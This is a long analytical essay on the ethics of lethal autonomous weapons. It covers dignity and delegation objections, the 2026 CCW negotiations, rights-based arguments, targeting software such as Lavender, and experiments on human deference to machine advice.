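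Saxon's argument does resemble the delegation objection in that greater accuracy does not answer it. If anything, accuracy makes matters worse, because officers who keep finding that the machine was right will probably stop checking. But an army could respond without giving up the machines. Airlines have their pilots fly by hand now and then to keep in practice, and an army could likewise rotate its officers through posts where they have to make hard decisions themselves.

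Ordinary war also does little to teach soldiers judgment. Saxon himself quotes the historian John Keegan on soldiers of the two world wars, many of whom felt tiny and abandoned among "vast impersonal forces". They had little opportunity to reflect, and some might have had more if machines had done the fighting.

A commenter on Pop's post argued more bluntly that people who use these weapons renounce their own dignity by leaving the decision to kill to a program with no access to morality. This seems right in some cases. A guard who tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot a prisoner degrades himself as well as wronging the prisoner, because the decision called for his judgment and he refused to use it. But an officer who decides, for good reasons, that men carrying mortars may be attacked in a certain place has used his judgment.

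### Dignity in the treaty talks

Some governments have taken up the argument from dignity. Pop cites statements by Chile in 2015 and Costa Rica in 2016 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents persons. The wording closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against objects, but only objects that are military by nature, like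 tanks and warships. A civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed wouldn't qualify, since they might have returned it by the time the weapon struck.

This rule would forbid the autonomous strike on the man with the mortar and permit the other three, but the reasons for it are mostly about risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant danger of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals will get hold of the weapons. The paper mentions ethical concerns in general terms but never dignity. The dangers it describes are absent from the strike on the track, where the missile selects the correct target and no one else is near.

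Officials state the principle more directly in public. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the ICRC as saying that it has for years urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, took a similar position before the conference in November 2026. He argued that machines cannot understand the value of human life, make the judgments the law requires, or answer for what goes wrong. His first point is close to the complaint that the victim is treated as an object, while the others concern error and responsibility.

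A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a human set the target's parameters, as when an officer enters "men carrying mortars". The draft does not contain the word dignity, but it says that fighters and civilians remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and that those in command should ensure due regard for ethical considerations.

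During the group's final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep a paragraph on human control that mentioned ethical considerations alongside legal obligations. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted text cut the reference to ethics and covered only humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

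The final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. That gives human control a narrower purpose than the campaigners have in mind. If people must stay in control so that attacks are lawful, a machine that reliably attacked only lawful targets would weaken the case for human control, but it would not affect the delegation objection.

The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. The month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate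 an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee. The ICRC cited that figure when it expressed regret at the conference's outcome.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend making it a binding protocol. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a sentence about ethics or a ban on targeting people.

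## Permission to decide and who can hold it

A treaty could settle which weapons armies may use, but it wouldn't explain why the officer may kill the man on the track at all. People ordinarily have a right that others not kill them, and the man commits no crime by carrying a mortar for his army. Skerker and colleagues hold that soldiers give up part of this right, but only to certain others, and that a machine cannot be one of them. Their argument is the most developed attempt to supply the premise that the delegation objection lacks.

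They rely on a distinction between two kinds of right. A claim-right is a right that someone else act or refrain from acting, so the other person always has a corresponding duty. A liberty-right is a permission, which a person has when she has no duty to refrain. When two boxers step into the ring, each gives up his claim-right against the other's punches and gains a liberty-right to punch back. A spectator who climbs into the ring and hits one of them has no such permission, because the boxers did not give up their claim-rights against him.

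Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think soldiers on opposite sides stand in a similar relation, which they call the martial contract. Their argument has four premises.

1. Combatants give up their claim-right against attack, but only to enemy combatants who can bear duties.
2. A machine cannot bear duties, so it cannot hold a permission to attack anyone.
3. Someone who has a permission to attack may not hand the task to a thing that cannot hold that permission.
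4. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon hands the task to it.

The officer therefore wrongs the man on the track in the autonomous case, however well the missile chooses. The three philosophers leave open whether saving enough lives could outweigh this wrong.

The argument deals well with two cases that were difficult for simpler premises. The medic may toss her coin because she isn't attacking either patient, so neither has to give up a right first. The sniper who shoots without thinking further may hold a permission to kill because he is able to act on moral reasons, even if he doesn't. Skerker and colleagues say that the permission depends on whether a soldier has this capacity, not on whether he exercises it. This explains, as nothing earlier did, why a capacity the sniper never used could matter to the man he shot.

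### The soldiers' bargain

The permission rests on everyone's duty to support just institutions. People have this duty because individuals alone can't protect some rights, such as the right to collective security. Supporting the police includes giving up one's claim-right against arrest, but only by officers who follow due process. The duty extends abroad, so a foreign police officer doesn't wrong a tourist by giving her orders. In wartime it extends even to the enemy's army, because that army protects its own people. Soldiers therefore give up their claim-right against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. They don't waive the right to life altogether, because then anyone could kill them. An enemy who makes them suffer needlessly still wrongs them.

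No soldier has signed such a contract. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model soldiers as having agreed to it. They apply the model only to volunteers and set aside a more complicated argument about conscripts. But the man on the track may be a conscript whom soldiers took from his village at eighteen. If the duty to support just institutions binds him anyway, it is unclear what enlisting adds. If it doesn't, the officer may have no permission to kill him in any of the four cases.

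The model also depends on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill, whichever side has the better cause. Skerker and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that no international authority can say which side is in the right. Critics known as revisionists reject the doctrine. If they are correct and the man is fighting a war of conquest, he has lost his protection by threatening people unjustly, not by any bargain, and it seems that his victims may stop him with a rifle, a dog or a missile. If the officer is fighting a war of conquest, he may not kill the man by any means. A revisionist might have other reasons to restrict autonomous weapons, but they wouldn't come from a contract between equals.

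Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reply that they are mainly trying to explain why people find killing by robot grotesque, and that anyone who believes in the equality of combatants will have this reaction whether or not that doctrine is true. This may explain the reaction, although it doesn't hold for everyone, and one of the three admits that he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist. But the officer wrongs the man only if the doctrine is true.

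Even a believer in the doctrine might wonder what soldiers would agree to. The rules are meant to let each army fight while limiting suffering, so soldiers choosing them in advance might welcome a weapon that reliably spared the wounded. To reject this argument, Skerker and colleagues have to say that the soldiers' preferences are irrelevant because nobody can give up a right to a machine. They compare it to ceding one's rights to a toaster.

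### What it takes to bear a duty

Skerker and colleagues list ten conditions for being a duty-bearer. Five make an agent morally responsible. She must act intentionally, be physically free to act or refrain, understand roughly how her actions affect people and things, form and carry out intentions, and form them in response to reasons. The other five make her morally mature. She must largely control her impulses, have interests that matter morally, appreciate the rights and duties involved, judge when duty requires her to hold back, and weigh whether to use her own rights when that would affect others. A landlord weighs her rights in this way when she delays evicting a tenant who fell behind on the rent because of illness.

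A small boy who doesn't hit his brother only because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature. Skerker and colleagues grant that a future weapon might recognise surrender, obey the laws of war and behave just as a responsible agent would. They think it still couldn't bear duties, because it couldn't grasp the value of human life. A person understands what other people's lives are worth to them by knowing what her own is worth to her. She knows that she will die, and she has worked at things she chose and been hurt when they failed. A machine, they write, "cannot fear death nor savor life". They think it is worse placed to understand the value of life than a sociopath, who at least values his own.

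This is a demanding condition. They remark that teenagers tend to be reckless because they think they are invincible, and armies recruit a lot of teenagers. But the condition only requires a capacity, which most nineteen-year-olds have. The same answer weakens one of Heller's criticisms, which targets the claim that a combatant must suffer psychologically over the decision to kill. A soldier who feels nothing on one occasion can still have the capacity to feel the weight of a killing.

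Organisations are a harder case. According to *AI and the future of IR*, both individual humans and formal organisations can have duties, and we naturally say that a state has a duty to feed its prisoners. A state doesn't fear death or grieve over failed projects. It acts through people who do, so the example may not refute the condition, but it suggests that a thing can have duties without feelings of its own. According to the article, today's machines fall short for a different reason: they lack what it calls "reflexive autonomy".

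A machine's lack of duties also causes a problem for the permission argument. If the missile has no duties, the man on the track never had a claim-right against it, just as he has none against a falling rock, so he had nothing to give up to it. His claim was against the officer, and the officer is the kind of being to whom soldiers do give up that claim.

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) finds a similar difficulty for any theory that appeals to people's rights to explain why harming them is wrong. Artificial agents choose whom to harm with some independence from people, but have neither rights nor duties. If violating a right means breaching a duty, it is hard to see how such an agent could violate anyone's rights. Eggert thinks it is inadequate to treat its victims as merely unlucky, like people struck by lightning, when, say, a self-driving car runs over an innocent pedestrian. She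 also thinks it would not be enough to program the machine to act as if it had duties, since a moral agent has to recognise moral reasons as such and care about getting things right.

Eggert suggests that the wrong may lie with the people who hand over the decision. In her view, people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to agents who can want to do the right thing, which is why nobody would make a psychopath a criminal judge. The man then has a claim against the officer, so the objection doesn't require him to have one against the missile. This duty is also a better basis for the delegation objection than a right that one can or cannot cede to a machine, because it doesn't depend on any contract between soldiers. But it covers only moral judgments, so Eggert sees no objection to a machine that sorts recycling, and she leaves open exactly when the duty applies. It would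 cover the decision about the boy at the checkpoint, but not the one about the man on the track if the officer has already judged that he may attack men with mortars there.

### Handing the task on

Skerker and colleagues use two comparisons from civilian life to support the ban on handing over a permission. A client lets her tax accountant see her financial records, but the accountant may not send them to another firm for assessment. A business executive may not transfer his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

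The accountant is wrong to send the files to the other firm because the client agreed to let only her look at them. The firm's staff can bear duties, so an inability to bear duties can't be what makes it wrong. To apply this explanation to war, we would already have to know that soldiers' permission to attack excludes using autonomous weapons. Besides, the accountant may type the figures into a spreadsheet, and no one thinks she has given the spreadsheet permission to read them.

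The daughter is a closer match, since she can't take on her father's role. If he says "get us a good price" and leaves the room, he has left a child to make a judgment that was his to make. But if he tells her to accept any offer above two million, he has made the decision and she only announces it. The other side may find this rude, but they can't complain that a child decided. "Anyone acting in a hostile way" is like asking for a good price, while "men carrying mortars" is much more like naming a figure.

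The answer therefore depends on whether the officer has handed over the attack or carried it out with a tool. Skerker and colleagues accept that a soldier who fires a gun does the targeting himself, as does a missile officer on a submarine who never sees the people he kills. They think an autonomous weapon is different because it targets people on its own. This raises the earlier dilemma about whether a thing can be both an instrument and a decider, which they answer by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake if he reacts a moment too late, and a moral mistake if he weighs the considerations wrongly. A machine might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do just by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes. It could then be sophisticated enough to take over the task of attacking without being a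 moral agent. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, also defends a middle category of systems that are more than artefacts and can be moral agents in a functional sense, though not in the full human sense.

Such machines may well be possible, but they wouldn't necessarily replace the officer as the attacker. A rifle sight that corrects for wind prevents practical mistakes, and one that flagged cameras would prevent empirical ones, but the soldier would still be the one shooting. Skerker and colleagues also concede that when a weapon is unsophisticated, the person who uses it does the killing and has handed nothing over. This may cover the missile on the track, which only has to recognise a man with a mortar. They don't say how sophisticated a weapon must be before its user stops being the attacker.

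They do reply to Robillard, who held that the machine only carries out decisions its designers made earlier. They argue that soldiers have no reciprocal relation with designers. If soldiers gave up their rights against weapons designers, the designers would have to give up theirs in return, and an enemy could permissibly kill an elderly engineer for an aircraft she worked on thirty years ago. This is a good reason not to treat the designers as the attackers. But the officer is a combatant, and in the autonomous case he chose the area and wrote the description himself.

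The ban on handing over a permission also assumes that what the officer may do with a machine depends on what the machine has permission to do. Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what a human would be wrong to do, partly because the programmer doesn't yet know who will gain and who will suffer, which can justify a choice that would be wrong if she knew. If they are right, we should judge the launch as a separate act. But an argument that relies on not knowing the victims won't reassure anyone who objects that the officer never saw the man.

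### Mines, dogs and a switch

On this account, a simple mine doesn't target anyone, so the soldier who buries it is the attacker, and he can hold a permission to attack. Suppose engineers add sensors that let the mine spare children and surrendering soldiers. At some stage the mine would presumably begin to target people on its own, and the soldier who laid it would begin to violate the rights of the enemy soldiers it kills, although those soldiers would be safer than before. Purves and Jenkins accepted a milder version of this result in earlier work with Strawser, but it is hard to believe that laying the mine with sensors wrongs enemy soldiers when it protects them better than the simple mine does.

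Skerker and colleagues say that an army of trained dogs or of children would wrong the enemy, because neither dogs nor children can bear duties. An army of children would surely wrong the children most. Real armies do use dogs, and Baker (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, considers dogs and mercenaries more useful comparisons for autonomous weapons than science fiction. A sentry who sets his dog on a raider he has seen has chosen the target himself, but a dog loose in a compound at night chooses its own targets, so the permission argument seems to condemn that use. Yet if the dog bit a raider, it would be odd for him to object that it cannot bear duties. He would have a much better complaint if it kept mauling him after he gave up.

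Baker's 2018 article in The Strategy Bridge predicts that armies will generally prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators know which mode it was in. Baker finds this practical difficulty awkward for the argument from dignity, though not enough to defeat it. It is a bigger problem for a bargain in which each army is supposed to benefit from the other's restraint, because neither could find out whether the other had switched to autonomous mode.

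### Changing places

In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Joshua Brand (2023) argues for a ban that would hold however good machines become. He objects that Asaro and Sparrow rely on what machines currently lack and look at the relation between attacker and target only from the attacker's side. He takes from Korsgaard the idea that a moral duty has authority over everyone, whatever their role. A civilian in a war zone can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must concede that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Brand infers that the two parties must be alike in their basic constitution, which he calls constitutive symmetry. Machines are not concerned with mortality as humans are, and he thinks they never will be, so he concludes that they can never share in the duties of war.

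Brand may be right about mortality, since a machine that engineers could restore from a copy would not face death as a soldier does, however clever it was. But the officer and the man on the track can change places. If the man's army had the same missile, he might have launched it at the officer, and each would have to accept from the other whatever he claimed for himself. The missile removes this symmetry only if it is one of the parties, which is the same assumption that Skerker and colleagues need. Duties also don't always require the parties to be alike. Korsgaard herself believes that people have duties to animals, even though animals cannot change places with people.

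Brand admits that a ban would be hard to defend if autonomous weapons cut casualties by even ten per cent, but he argues that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths, so armies could reduce them by changing strategy instead. But an army could change its strategy and also use autonomous weapons.

### A machine that could hold the permission

Unlike Brand, Skerker and colleagues think a machine could in principle hold a permission to kill. They argue that soldiers give up their rights to beings who can reason morally and who understand the value of life, whether or not those beings are human. They find it incredible that a machine would ever meet these conditions, mainly because they doubt that a machine could feel anything. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because these systems are incapable of critical self-reflection,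 but they don't rule out that future systems might have both.

In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, an essay shortlisted for the Berggruen Prize competition, Haiden (2025) argues that consciousness is what the critics really care about. He imagines a weapon that deliberates at length about how to preserve human life, kills rarely, and risks its own destruction to avoid killing. It could hardly be called unthinking. If critics would still object to it, Haiden suggests, they must be objecting that it has no experiences and so can't appreciate that its victim has a point of view.

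He then asks why that should wrong the victim. Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano recital. She does her job earnestly, but the newspaper seems to have shown the pianist some disrespect. Haiden thinks this is the best case for the objection but doubts it succeeds, because people can interpret the same act differently. The pianist might be delighted if the critic had a large readership. Haiden concludes that killing by a non-conscious machine doesn't necessarily violate dignity, and that people first have to settle which acts express respect for conscious life.

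The example also depends on what the newspaper wants done. A review is a judgment of the music, so it needs someone who can hear what is good in it. If the newspaper only wanted to know how many people came, it could use a turnstile to count them, and the pianist would have no reason to mind.

On Skerker and colleagues' view, consciousness alone wouldn't give a machine permission to kill. A dog is conscious but can't bear duties, and neither could a machine that felt pain but had no grasp of moral reasons. A conscious machine that was also a moral agent would not be a mere instrument, so the delegation objection would not apply to it. An officer who sent it to fight would be sending a soldier, and would have to ask whether it had agreed to fight and whether it could refuse an order. The enemy would have to let it surrender.

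## What the human contributes in decision support and semi-autonomous weapons

Armies' machines are not moral agents, but some do part of the work of a strike and leave the rest to people. In The Strategy Bridge, Pfaff claims that the people's part can be enough to preserve respect when they act on a decision-support system's output. He also claims that a semi-autonomous weapon, which makes some of the decisions, comes between the attacker and the target but may not break the relation between them.

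Taken literally, the first claim is easy to satisfy. A clerk who posts whatever letters the computer prints is acting on its output, even if she doesn't know what they say. An officer could approve strikes in the same way. But Pfaff sets a higher standard in a footnote, where he writes that the person who decides to harm someone understands that he is harming another person and considers "reasons not to do it". An officer who approves strikes as the clerk posts letters does neither. So whether a human approved the strike on the man on the track matters less than what he understood and considered before approving it.

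Pfaff adds that even a machine that detects several relevant facts considers only reasons to harm. That isn't obviously true, since a list of hospitals to avoid gives a weapon, in the same loose sense, a reason not to fire. He has a better point about judges, who can work out what is relevant as a case goes on and don't have to fix it beforehand. A letter from home might be a reason to spare an enemy, but nobody would think to include it in a list drawn up in advance.

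### The steps of a strike

A strike involves at least six steps. Somebody or something has to set the criteria for who may be attacked, find candidates, judge the evidence about each one, weigh the harm to others, approve the attack, and call it off if circumstances change. The table shows who or what takes each step in the four versions of the strike on the man with the mortar.

| Step | Unaided | Decision-support | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
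|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Officer, under the army's rules | Officer, under the army's rules, and the engineers who chose which signs count | Officer, under the army's rules | Officer, who writes the description, and the people who trained the classifier |
| Finding candidates | Officer | Software | Officer | Missile |
| Judging the evidence | Officer | Software, then officer | Officer | Missile |
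| Weighing harm to others | Officer, for this strike | Officer, for this strike | Officer, for this strike | Officer, for the whole area in advance |
| Approving | Officer, for this man | Officer, for this man | Officer, for this man | Officer, for anyone who fits |
| Calling it off | Officer, until the last seconds | Officer, until the last seconds | Nobody after launch | Nobody after launch |

In the semi-autonomous case, the officer has taken the first five steps before the missile acts on its own, and the missile only has to follow the man he chose. In the decision-support case, the software has found the man and judged the evidence before the officer starts reading. If it matters that a machine comes between two persons, it should matter more in decision support, which is the reverse of what Pfaff suggests. The comparison depends on the weapon, though, because the Pentagon's directive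 also lets a semi-autonomous weapon search for targets and draw the operator's attention to them, and a weapon that does this also serves as a decision-support system.

Respect doesn't seem to require that a person find the possible targets. Armies have long used dogs and radar to find their enemies, and detecting a man by radar doesn't insult him. It is good if someone can call off a strike, but respect doesn't seem to require that either, since no one can call back an artillery shell. It does seem to require that a person set the criteria, because an officer who decides that men carrying mortars are open to attack, and men carrying firewood are not, is deciding who has a claim not to be killed. Similarly, software might estimate that three people are asleep in the next house, but a person has to decide whether the attack is worth their deaths.

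Judging the evidence involves the factual question of whether the grey shape has a mortar on its shoulder, which the officer may leave to whichever person or machine answers it most reliably. It also involves the moral question of how sure he must be before killing someone. An engineer who sets a classifier to fire at 80 per cent confidence instead of 95 has answered that moral question for everyone the missile might be fired at, perhaps while thinking of it as a technical setting. The officer ought at least to know the setting and agree with it.

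So respect requires people to answer the moral questions, at whatever step these come up, but it may not require a human to carry out any particular step. This view is close to the narrower version of the delegation objection, on which it is wrong to let a mere instrument settle a question that someone ought to decide by weighing moral reasons.

Dividing up the work of a strike creates a danger, because everyone can assume that somebody else has done the thinking. In a badly run office, one clerk checks the signature on an invoice and another checks the sum, but neither asks whether the firm received the goods. Similarly, the engineer may rely on the officer to catch the software's mistakes while the officer relies on the engineer to have prevented them. An officer has to approve the strike so that someone brings the answers together and can say why this man was open to attack.

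### When approval is a decision

An officer's approval is a real decision only if good reasons could have led him to refuse. He therefore needs time, access to the evidence, the power to refuse, and a willingness to consider reasons against the attack. Courts face a similar problem when an official approves a computer's score.

How much time an officer needs depends on what he has to find out. A few seconds of video may be enough to see a mortar, but nobody can read a month of intercepted calls in that time. An officer who has only a few seconds must therefore trust the software about everything the calls are supposed to show.

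An officer who sees only a name and a score of 87 doesn't have access to the evidence, because he can't examine what the score is based on. It also helps if some of the evidence comes from outside the software. An officer who checks a score against another screen of the same software is much like the man Wittgenstein imagined, who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true.

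Every army would say that its officers have the power to refuse, but that power can be hard to use. Suppose a commander expects fifty targets by morning and demands a written explanation only when an officer rejects one. Each rejection then gives the officer more work and leaves him further from fifty, so he has an incentive to approve.

Even an officer with an hour to spare, the whole file and a patient commander may read the file only for signs that the software is right. Pfaff's footnote is about this last condition, willingness, which is the hardest to check from outside. An officer who approves ninety-nine names out of a hundred may have a good list, so an army would learn less from counting refusals than from slipping in some names that should be rejected. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

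Some people who object to autonomous weapons would not insist on these conditions. For Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, an officer who approves names without reading them still has permission to kill, whatever else he does wrong, because he is capable of moral reasoning. On Sparrow's view, however, the officer fails the man he kills because he never acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked.

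Sparrow's view seems closer to what people want when they ask for a human in the loop (a person who must approve each attack). If having a capable person present were enough, an army could meet that demand by hiring someone to press a button.

### Targeting software in Gaza and elsewhere

The best-known test of these conditions is Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe it as essentially a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, finds buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action, and has likened Gospel to a glorified Excel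 sheet.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported interviewees' claims that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although an internal check had found about one name in ten to be wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

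In both accounts a human approved the attacks, but they differ on how much he checked first. Suppose the analysts' account is right, and a list of 1,000 names contains 100 mistakes. An officer who only checks whether each target is male will catch only the mistakes that involve women. He approves every other name without considering whether the man is a fighter, and he has neither the time nor the evidence to consider it. If the military's account is right, an analyst did consider whether each man was a fighter, and the approvals may well have been real decisions.

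Comparing the software to a spreadsheet doesn't help the military's case much. A spreadsheet that ranks employees by sales is a very simple tool, but a manager who dismisses the bottom ten without reading further has let it determine who is dismissed. Evidence of how often analysts rejected a name, and how long they spent on the names they accepted, would help more.

Less is public about how American officers use Maven. Pfaff's article opens with Google's decision in 2018 to stop working on the project because many of the people it wanted to keep opposed military uses of their research. If the recommendations on the Maven dashboard become more specific, as Horowitz thinks they may, the conditions for approval will matter more. A commander who is shown only where the enemy's trucks are still has to decide whether to attack them, but if the screen ranks three ways of attacking, he may choose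 the best of the three without noticing that leaving the trucks alone wasn't an option on the list.

Some software might make the evidence easier to reach. The American company Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from satellites, radar and other sources, can ask questions in plain language about its recommendations. This would help if the answers led an officer back to the original photograph or phone call. But if he only gets a fluent summary from the same software, he has to trust that output too. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

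The human part may be easier to protect with semi-autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that it says can guide a drone to its target after the operator loses the connection. If the operator picked the target before the connection failed, he made the whole decision and lost only the chance to call it off. Wood and colleagues think that such "last mile" autonomy mostly raises worries about reliability, whereas software that recommends targets lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. But a drone that picks its own target after losing the connection is acting as an autonomous weapon, even if the operator expected to choose the target when he launched it.

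### Experiments on deference

Psychologists can test whether people weigh a machine's advice or just follow it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments using a simulated drone war. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

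The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire 61.9 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed they were right in only 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people online deferred to the robot 67.3 per cent of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people still deferred 65.1 per cent of the time when it was a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box.

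It is reasonable to listen to advice when unsure. Participants who changed their answers after the robot disagreed had been less confident at first than those who didn't, and in the second experiment people on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been better, they would often have been right to change their answers. But they had no good evidence that it was, because nobody told them during the game which answers were correct. An officer who approves names drawn from phone records may be in the same position, since he may never learn who the dead man was.

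The robot's advice also led people to decide against firing, and participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified enemies. So the experiments show that people follow bad advice about killing, but not that machines make them more eager to kill. Holbrook and colleagues note that their game was nothing like a real military procedure, and recommend further studies with soldiers and police.

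In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee watched twelve clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and clicked to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly.

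Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored them. The researchers also suggest that people trust their own eyes more than second-hand information. With 81 participants, they could have missed a small effect. In one set of clips, the trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and the labels didn't measurably help. An officer who ignores a correct label has made his own decision, but he may still shoot a photographer as a result.

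The two studies may be more consistent than they seem. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had barely seen, while the Australian trainees could watch the stranger for themselves. If people trust the machine mainly when they can't see the answer, the Australian result is least reassuring about systems like Lavender, whose users can't tell from a video whether a man belongs to an armed group.

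Experience with AI also affects how far people defer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answers too much, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. They gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent also made a difference. A short training course might therefore make army officers more deferential, but this is a guess, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

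These three studies are about facts, such as whether a picture showed an enemy. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested advice about a moral choice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Then, in an imaginary war, they had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which meant about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, which meant about four million.

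Each cadet chose once without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Next, the adviser recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

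The human adviser had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the robot wasn't the problem. However, the groups were small, and the cadets may have been thoughtfully considering each side of the choice in turn. It is more worrying that the advice contained no new facts. If an officer's view of how many civilians may die depends on which recommendation he read last, whoever decides what the screen shows last has considerable influence over who lives.

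An army could try to reduce this influence by having the officer write down his own judgment before he sees the software's, or by showing him the recommendation only when he asks for it. Holbrook and colleagues mention both ideas and cite a study in which similar measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. These measures may not work as well in war, and the first is no use if the officer has nothing to judge until the software gives him a name.

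### Participants and thermostats

Some scholars conclude from findings like these that it's a mistake to call decision support a tool. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (International Affairs), Johnson (2025) argues that such systems are "active participants in an evolving decision ecology". He fears that automation bias and the tendency to treat these systems as human will weaken people's moral agency. His proposed safeguards include mandatory ways to override the system, training for particular situations, and measures to keep people's trust in line with its reliability. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Johnson warns that an army that automates its decision-making could unintentionally turn AI into a strategic actor in war.

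Calling decision-support software an "active participant" could mean either that it influences what the officer decides or that it weighs reasons alongside the officer. The software certainly participates in the first sense, but so does a restaurant menu, since a diner who would have liked plain toast may never think of it if it isn't listed. To participate in the second sense, the software would have to be something like an agent, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it is. Johnson's safeguards are sensible even on the weaker reading, because a designer who knows that a list of options steers people has good reason to think about what to put at the top.

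Wood (2026), writing in Ethics and Information Technology, denies that machines decide anything. He defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, and thinks decision support may be the greater threat to human control. A man who sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature without watching the heating. If the room is still dangerously cold for a colleague who comes to a meeting with an illness, the man has failed in a duty but still controls his thermostat.

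Wood thinks officers can control an autonomous weapon in much the same way, by setting limits before launch. They can choose a weapon with a short range or a small warhead and confine it to a set place and time. They can decide which sensors must confirm a target before the weapon attacks, what confidence level it requires, and which markings rule out an attack. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A careful officer would keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home. Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks human control depends on the policy loop.

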